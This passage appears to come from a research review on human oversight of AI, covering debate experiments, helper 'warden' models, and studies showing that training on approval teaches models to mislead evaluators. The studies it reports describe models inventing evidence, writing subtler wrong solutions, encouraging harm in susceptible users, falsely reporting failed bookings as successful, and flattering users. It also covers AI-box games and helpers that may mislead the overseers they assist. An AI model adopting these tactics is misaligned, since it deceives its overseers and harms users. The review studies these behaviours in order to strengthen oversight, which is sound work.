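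Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether debate also works on people with firm opinions. They recruited 68 online participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after questioning either two versions of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one version arguing a randomly assigned side. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single version, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

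The table shows how often people changed their answers, depending on how confident they had been at the start.

| Initial confidence | Right answers abandoned, single adviser | Right answers abandoned, debate | Wrong answers corrected, single adviser | Wrong answers corrected, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40.7% | 11.8% | 53.6% | 61.5% |
| Moderate | 35.6% | 20.2% | 46.5% | 50.0% |
| High | 26.7% | 13.1% | 41.9% | 33.3% |

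People abandoned far fewer right answers in debates than with a single adviser, and the differences in how often they corrected wrong ones were small enough to be due to chance. Debates therefore improved their discernment, because people who had merely become more stubborn would also have corrected fewer wrong answers. When the single adviser argued for a falsehood, about half of the people who had been right gave up their answer.

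*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* reports a similar pattern from a larger project with 507 online participants and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific developments. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

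The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but debate's advantage over a single adviser may be smaller than it appears, because the debate group started ten points lower. The groups finished about nine points apart, and with only 80 to 90 people in each, that difference could be due to chance. The experiment adds some support to Rahman and colleagues' result, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

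Combining judges' votes improved accuracy more than having the judges talk. When the researchers took a vote within small groups and gave more weight to confident judges, 65.3% of the decisions were correct. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual judges' accuracy. A company could therefore have several overseers read the same debate and record their decisions separately before discussing it.

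Recchia and colleagues ran a harder test of debate in another experiment, with 192 online participants. The AI answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants could ask it anything. Half of them first read arguments the AI had written for both possible answers. This group finished with 73% correct answers and the others with 69%, but the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy in the main analysis. Neither group was more accurate than the AI.

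The different result probably comes from how often the adviser was right. When the adviser is wrong half the time, people have a lot to gain from hearing the other side. When it is usually right, they can do well by agreeing with it, and reading an argument for the wrong answer can lead them to make some mistakes. Even so, participants who read both arguments did better on the questions where the AI was wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the result needs repeating.

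Some participants in this experiment caught the AI's mistakes by getting it to contradict itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that a competent deceiver would avoid contradicting itself, so overseers may not be able to rely on this method. An opposing debater could still help, because it can use outside evidence to challenge even a consistent story.

The judges in these experiments from 2025 and 2026 were lay participants, chosen to know less than the AI about the question. Specialists should follow a technical exchange better, but might gain less from it because they would have noticed more of the flaws themselves. The only hint about this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* is that people who were less confident at the start improved by about four points more than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

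### Helpers that make the same mistakes

A helper may have the same blind spots as the system it checks, a problem the physician trial largely avoided. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and a helper catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of the ten errors, two get through. If it shares five, it misses those and catches four of the other five, so six get through. The overseer may also trust those six answers more because the helper didn't flag them.

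Adding more helpers won't fix this if they are all alike. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* also tested panels of AI judges, some of them prompted to hold false beliefs. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time during discussion and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favoured the truth. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come only from using different models.

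A company can reduce shared errors by using helpers from several developers, as the physician trial did, although those models may share much of their training data. The overseer is another source of independent judgment. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, people's accuracy fell much less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI. This is another reason for overseers to record their own opinion first.

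A helper may also know too little to be useful. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* cites work from 2026 in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is a serious problem when the overseer is a specialist and the helper has to be a weaker model that the company trusts.

Wardens seem to need less ability. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations in which AI models replaced the human participants. The manipulative model succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak warden and 10.8% with one as capable as itself. Noticing that someone is applying pressure may be easier than checking whether a technical claim is true. But the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. The manipulator's standard instructions also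 did not mention a warden, so it had no reason to write messages to get past one.

### Helpers that persuade

A helper can also mislead the overseer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe their own monitor as "a second layer of persuasion operating on the first" and recommend an independent audit. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) raises a similar concern about detailed AI critiques, which can cover a lot of evidence but also affect which issues the human supervisor looks at. For example, an overseer might check the five flaws a critique lists and not look for others.

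People may trust a helper more than its record justifies. Participants in the warden experiment rated their trust in the helper at 3.9 out of 5 on average, although it had sometimes warned them about honest advice. They learned only after the study which conversations had been manipulative, so they had little chance to discover the helper's mistakes. An employer could use test cases with known answers to show overseers how often the helper is wrong.

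Designers can limit a helper's influence by having it show people only evidence and give no verdicts, as Jain and colleagues did. But Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations suggest that this could make a warden less effective. The manipulative model's success rate was 23 points lower when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed notice of risk. Letting a helper explain its concerns may therefore protect people better, but also make it easier for the helper to mislead them.

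How well an AI helper protects someone depends largely on whether they can check its explanation. In one conversation, the warden objected that a coding assistant had asked for access to the whole home directory, which a website project didn't need. The participant could confirm this by reading the request. In another, the warden told a participant that an adviser, which was in fact honest, was raising doubts about their preferred candidate to overturn their decision. The participant couldn't check the adviser's motive, but could have checked whether the doubts were justified.

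## Does resistance survive when the AI is trained to win approval?

Some resistance probably survives, but less than tests on ordinary mistakes would suggest, because training on an overseer's approval rewards wrong answers that the overseer can't catch. In one experiment with human evaluators and several with simulated ones, such training made models more misleading, although critics have found serious flaws in the experiment with humans.

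### Selection for approval

Suppose lay judges accept 40% of ordinary wrong answers and experts accept 10%. Suppose also that 1% of wrong answers are of a rare kind that both groups accept 90% of the time, perhaps because neither group has the data needed to spot the error. Lay judges would then accept 40.5% of all wrong answers (0.99 × 40% + 0.01 × 90%), and experts would accept 10.8%. The rare kind hardly affects these averages, so an ordinary test of the experts would probably miss it.

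Now suppose the system generates 100 wrong answers and submits one of the rare kind whenever it has one. The chance that it has at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lay judges then accept its submission about 72% of the time and experts about 61%. The experts' advantage falls from 30 percentage points to 11, even though both groups are as likely as before to accept each kind of answer.

The result depends on the assumption that experts are as helpless as lay judges against the rare kind. The table varies that assumption for the experts only.

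| Rare kind, for experts | Wrong answers made | Lay judges accept | Experts accept | Experts' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for lay judges | 100 | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Same as for lay judges | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Ten times rarer | 100 | 72% | 18% | 54 |
| Ten times rarer | 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 29 |
| Accepted 30% of the time | 100 | 72% | 23% | 49 |
| Accepted 30% of the time | 1,000 | 90% | 30% | 60 |

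If expertise makes the rare kind of answer rarer, experts keep their lead for longer, but a system can undo that benefit by making ten times as many attempts. If expertise instead makes such answers easier to catch, the protection is permanent, because experts who accept 30% of them will never accept more than that, however long the system searches.

Training has a similar effect without generating 100 answers to every question. It makes a system more likely to produce answers like those that won approval before, whether or not anything in the system aims to deceive. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this process formally, linking people's recorded preferences to a bias in the reward, and that bias to a change in the model's behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues used selection more literally, with a reward model that picked the most persuasive of several drafts.

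Some errors get past nearly everyone with moderate skill, as in the hardest of Dissanayake and colleagues' programming tasks. Nobody has measured how common such errors are for experts.

The example also leaves out right answers, which approval rewards too. If the system can find a right answer and the overseer recognises it, the system gains little by searching for a convincing wrong one. Selection is therefore most dangerous when the system can't work out the right answer or the overseer can't recognise it.

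### Training against human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training on human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, and paid people to judge the models' work, with a bonus for being right. The 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question. The ten programmers, students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers had used a trial round to drop candidates who judged poorly, were careless or cheated.

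The training used none of these evaluators' ratings. For the stories, the reward came from a model trained either on other people's judgments of similar answers or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For the programs, the reward came from passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

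| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Stories, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Training barely improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but evaluators' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reduced effort doesn't explain the rise, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

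The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, which led evaluators to rely on tests. In one case the trained model's program passed only about a third of the benchmark's tests, but it passed all three that the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program passed more of the benchmark's tests, yet the evaluator saw what was missing because the code was clear.

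Other researchers found the flaws when they tried to build on this work. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports that the training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories. Since neither the model nor the reward model could determine which answer was right, the model could increase its reward mainly by making its answers sound right.

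Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with full stories instead of shortened ones, a newer model and some other changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, accuracy had slipped as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing and no longer fell as the reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains much of the problem, but not all of it.

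The critics did not repeat the part with human evaluators. They also found shortened text in roughly a third of the problems in the programming experiment. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect on programmers. The post includes a reply from Wen's team, who argue that such shortening is common in training software and that hiding the story imitates the situation of real reviewers, who have no time to check long sources.

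Wen and colleagues' figures probably overstate what happens when raters are well informed and the task is within the model's ability. But an overseer reviewing research that nobody can fully check is in a similar position to the reward model that was not given the story, so the experiment may be a better guide to the hardest part of an overseer's work than to ordinary training.

The study is weaker evidence about expertise, because the researchers did not compare evaluators of different ability. The programmers were the closest to specialists, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from under a third to nearly half.

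### A susceptible few

An average can also hide a system that misleads only some people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3, an open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Micah Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, in which he and his co-authors accept that training on users' feedback can lead models to mislead them.

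In one setting the model acted as a therapist. Susceptible users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence, and the others did not. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their harmful behaviour, while advising everyone else properly. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

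The researchers designed the susceptible users to behave this way, so the experiment cannot show how many real people would. But a company that measured only its overseers' average resistance could similarly miss a system that had learned which of them to target. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many of them share. An overseer who talks with the system gives it more information about themselves.

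The one well-documented case with real users is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was probably one of several changes that together caused the problem.

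Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None specifically reported flattery, and the users who tried the model liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. Experience seems to have given the testers some protection that users lacked, but it made no difference because the company gave more weight to users' approval.

### Stubborn judges

Training an AI to persuade a judge who is harder to convince might teach it to use better evidence or to lie more. Wei, Desai and colleagues tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), using historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A language model acting as prosecutor tried to persuade another model, acting as juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. The researchers rewarded it for raising the juror's stated probability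 of conviction, which started at 50% for a neutral juror and 10% for a stubborn one.

After 100 rounds of training, one prosecutor invented evidence in 73% of the cases it argued to the neutral juror and in nearly all of those it argued to the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, it went from about one invention per case to more than six. Before training, it moved this juror from 10% to about 59% on average. Afterwards it moved the juror to about 96%, so the juror's initial reluctance had almost no effect on where it ended up.

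This juror resembled a generally suspicious overseer because it started with a low opinion of the prosecution's case whatever the evidence. Discernment might have worked better, since anyone who compared the prosecutor's claims with the list could have rejected the invented ones, and models recognised the later inventions more easily than the early ones. Because the jurors were language models, the experiment shows only how a stubborn judge can affect training, not how a stubborn person would react.

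### Forewarned gatekeepers

Wen and colleagues do not report warning their evaluators that the models might mislead them. The gatekeepers in Yudkowsky's AI-box games were warned, and some still let the AI out. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, an account by a later player, a release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it, so the AI cannot win by a trick of wording.

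In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage later lost two more games as the AI, one of them with $750 at stake. A player called lessdazed organised a series in which gatekeepers declared beforehand that they would not give way, and the gatekeeper in the first game held out.

Confident, forewarned people therefore sometimes give way, but nobody knows how often. Yudkowsky's three wins in five games are statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The players were also volunteers who chose which games to play and report. Because the conversations are normally secret, outsiders can't tell whether a winning argument would have worked on an overseer or depended on the game's fictional setting. And a gatekeeper can always win by refusing everything, which an overseer can't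 do.

### Checking answers against the truth

The most direct remedy is to reward the system for being right. Wen and colleagues retrained their models with rewards for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The models became more accurate, and evaluators accepted far fewer of their wrong answers than they did from models trained for approval. On the story questions, the explanations became less convincing, so evaluators more often said they were unsure.

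That experiment checked every answer, whereas a company could probably afford to check only a sample. Suppose a wrong answer earns one point for approval unless the company checks it, and the company checks one answer in 20. The penalty for a caught answer would have to exceed 19 points for wrong answers to lose points on average. Random checks can therefore work, but only if the penalties are large and the system can't predict which answers the company will check.

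The check must also not rely on another person's impression. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who read a few examples may be misled in the same way as their evaluators. Repeating an experiment or running hidden tests would avoid this. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters a simulation of an answer's consequences before they judge the answer, but this helps only as far as the simulation is accurate.

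Companies could also test overseers using questions with known answers. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) recommends questions that are too hard for people to answer unaided, with one AI arguing well for the correct answer and another arguing for a wrong one. This would measure overseers' discernment in the cases where an AI trained to win approval is most likely to exploit them. Telling overseers their results may not be enough, since feedback made the students in Jones and colleagues' study warier but no more discerning. Companies should also use the results to change how they reward the AI's answers in training.

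### Rotating overseers

If a different person reviews each answer, the system can't adapt to one person's habits. In the invented example, suppose each of ten experts has a separate blind spot covering 1% of wrong answers, and the system doesn't know who will review its answer. An answer aimed at one expert's blind spot reaches that expert only a tenth of the time. The experts would accept about 18% of such answers, compared with 90% if they all shared the same blind spot.

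The evidence suggests that evaluators share many weaknesses. In Wen and colleagues' study, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the models were trained, although the models had never trained on these evaluators' ratings. New overseers brought in by a company would be in a similar position.

Pooling people's judgments has the same limitation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and rewarded whichever version a majority of 20 simulated people with varied personalities preferred. Misleading or otherwise harmful content still increased in nine of ten comparisons, though often from a low level. For example, the share of one model's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. In a separate test, real people chose one trained model's product descriptions over the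 original model's 56% of the time, so the training also had some effect on people outside the simulated audience.

Rotating overseers is therefore likely to help most when they have different training and methods, and when the system can't tell who is reading. It may offer little more protection than a single overseer if they are all specialists from the same laboratory.

### Retraining overseers

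Overseers could also study the arguments that fooled them. The best evidence that this can work comes from experiments on models. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model to write solutions to school mathematics problems and a smaller one to check them. They instructed the writer to produce a correct solution in some cases and a convincing wrong one in others. In each round, they retrained the checker on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones written to fool it, and then trained the writer against the new checker.

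The checker became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the honest solutions, but worse at judging the deceptive ones, whose errors had become subtler. The researchers had not retrained these people. The experiment therefore supports retraining overseers, but also suggests that one who misses a round of retraining may fall behind the AI.

Later work has focused on improving the models. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses a separate model to rewrite a finished solution so that the checker can assess it, because training one model to be both correct and easy to check had reduced accuracy. *HARVE* (2026) collects pairs of answers in which a reward model scored the flawed one higher, and uses them to edit how that model calculates its scores.

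People learn more slowly than an AI system, which could produce new arguments much faster than a company could run courses for its overseers. Sagarin and colleagues' students resisted fake experts better after seeing how one had fooled them, but the advertisements in that study were not changed to get around the training. Retraining also requires someone to discover that the overseer was fooled, so it depends on the same checks against the truth.

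### Limiting optimisation

A developer can also limit how hard the system searches for approval by stopping training early, penalising changes from the starting model or allowing fewer drafts. In the original example, a system that produces 10 wrong answers instead of 100 gets its submission past the experts 18% of the time instead of 61%. However, a shorter search also finds fewer good answers.

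Experiments support both halves of this trade-off. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites a 2023 result that answers' true quality falls predictably as training on a learned reward takes a model further from its starting point. El and Zou cite work in which penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point reduced harmful behaviour but also made the model less capable. Choosing among drafts made Hackenburg and colleagues' models only slightly less accurate, so a small amount of selection may do little damage. None of this work shows how much training would be safe with expert overseers.

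Developers could instead penalise particular tactics. When Wei and colleagues did this in the Old Bailey cases, their two models used fewer than half as many misleading or coercive tactics, but became only about a quarter more persuasive during training. Lies and distortions were harder to reduce than pressure on the juror. Showing the models examples of honest persuasion beforehand helped at first, but the benefit faded when the models were again rewarded only for changing the juror's mind.

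A penalty also works only if a judge detects the tactic, and training can favour tactics the judge misses. One of Williams and colleagues' simulated assistants learned to tell users that failed travel bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying about the bookings and began talking users out of their trips.
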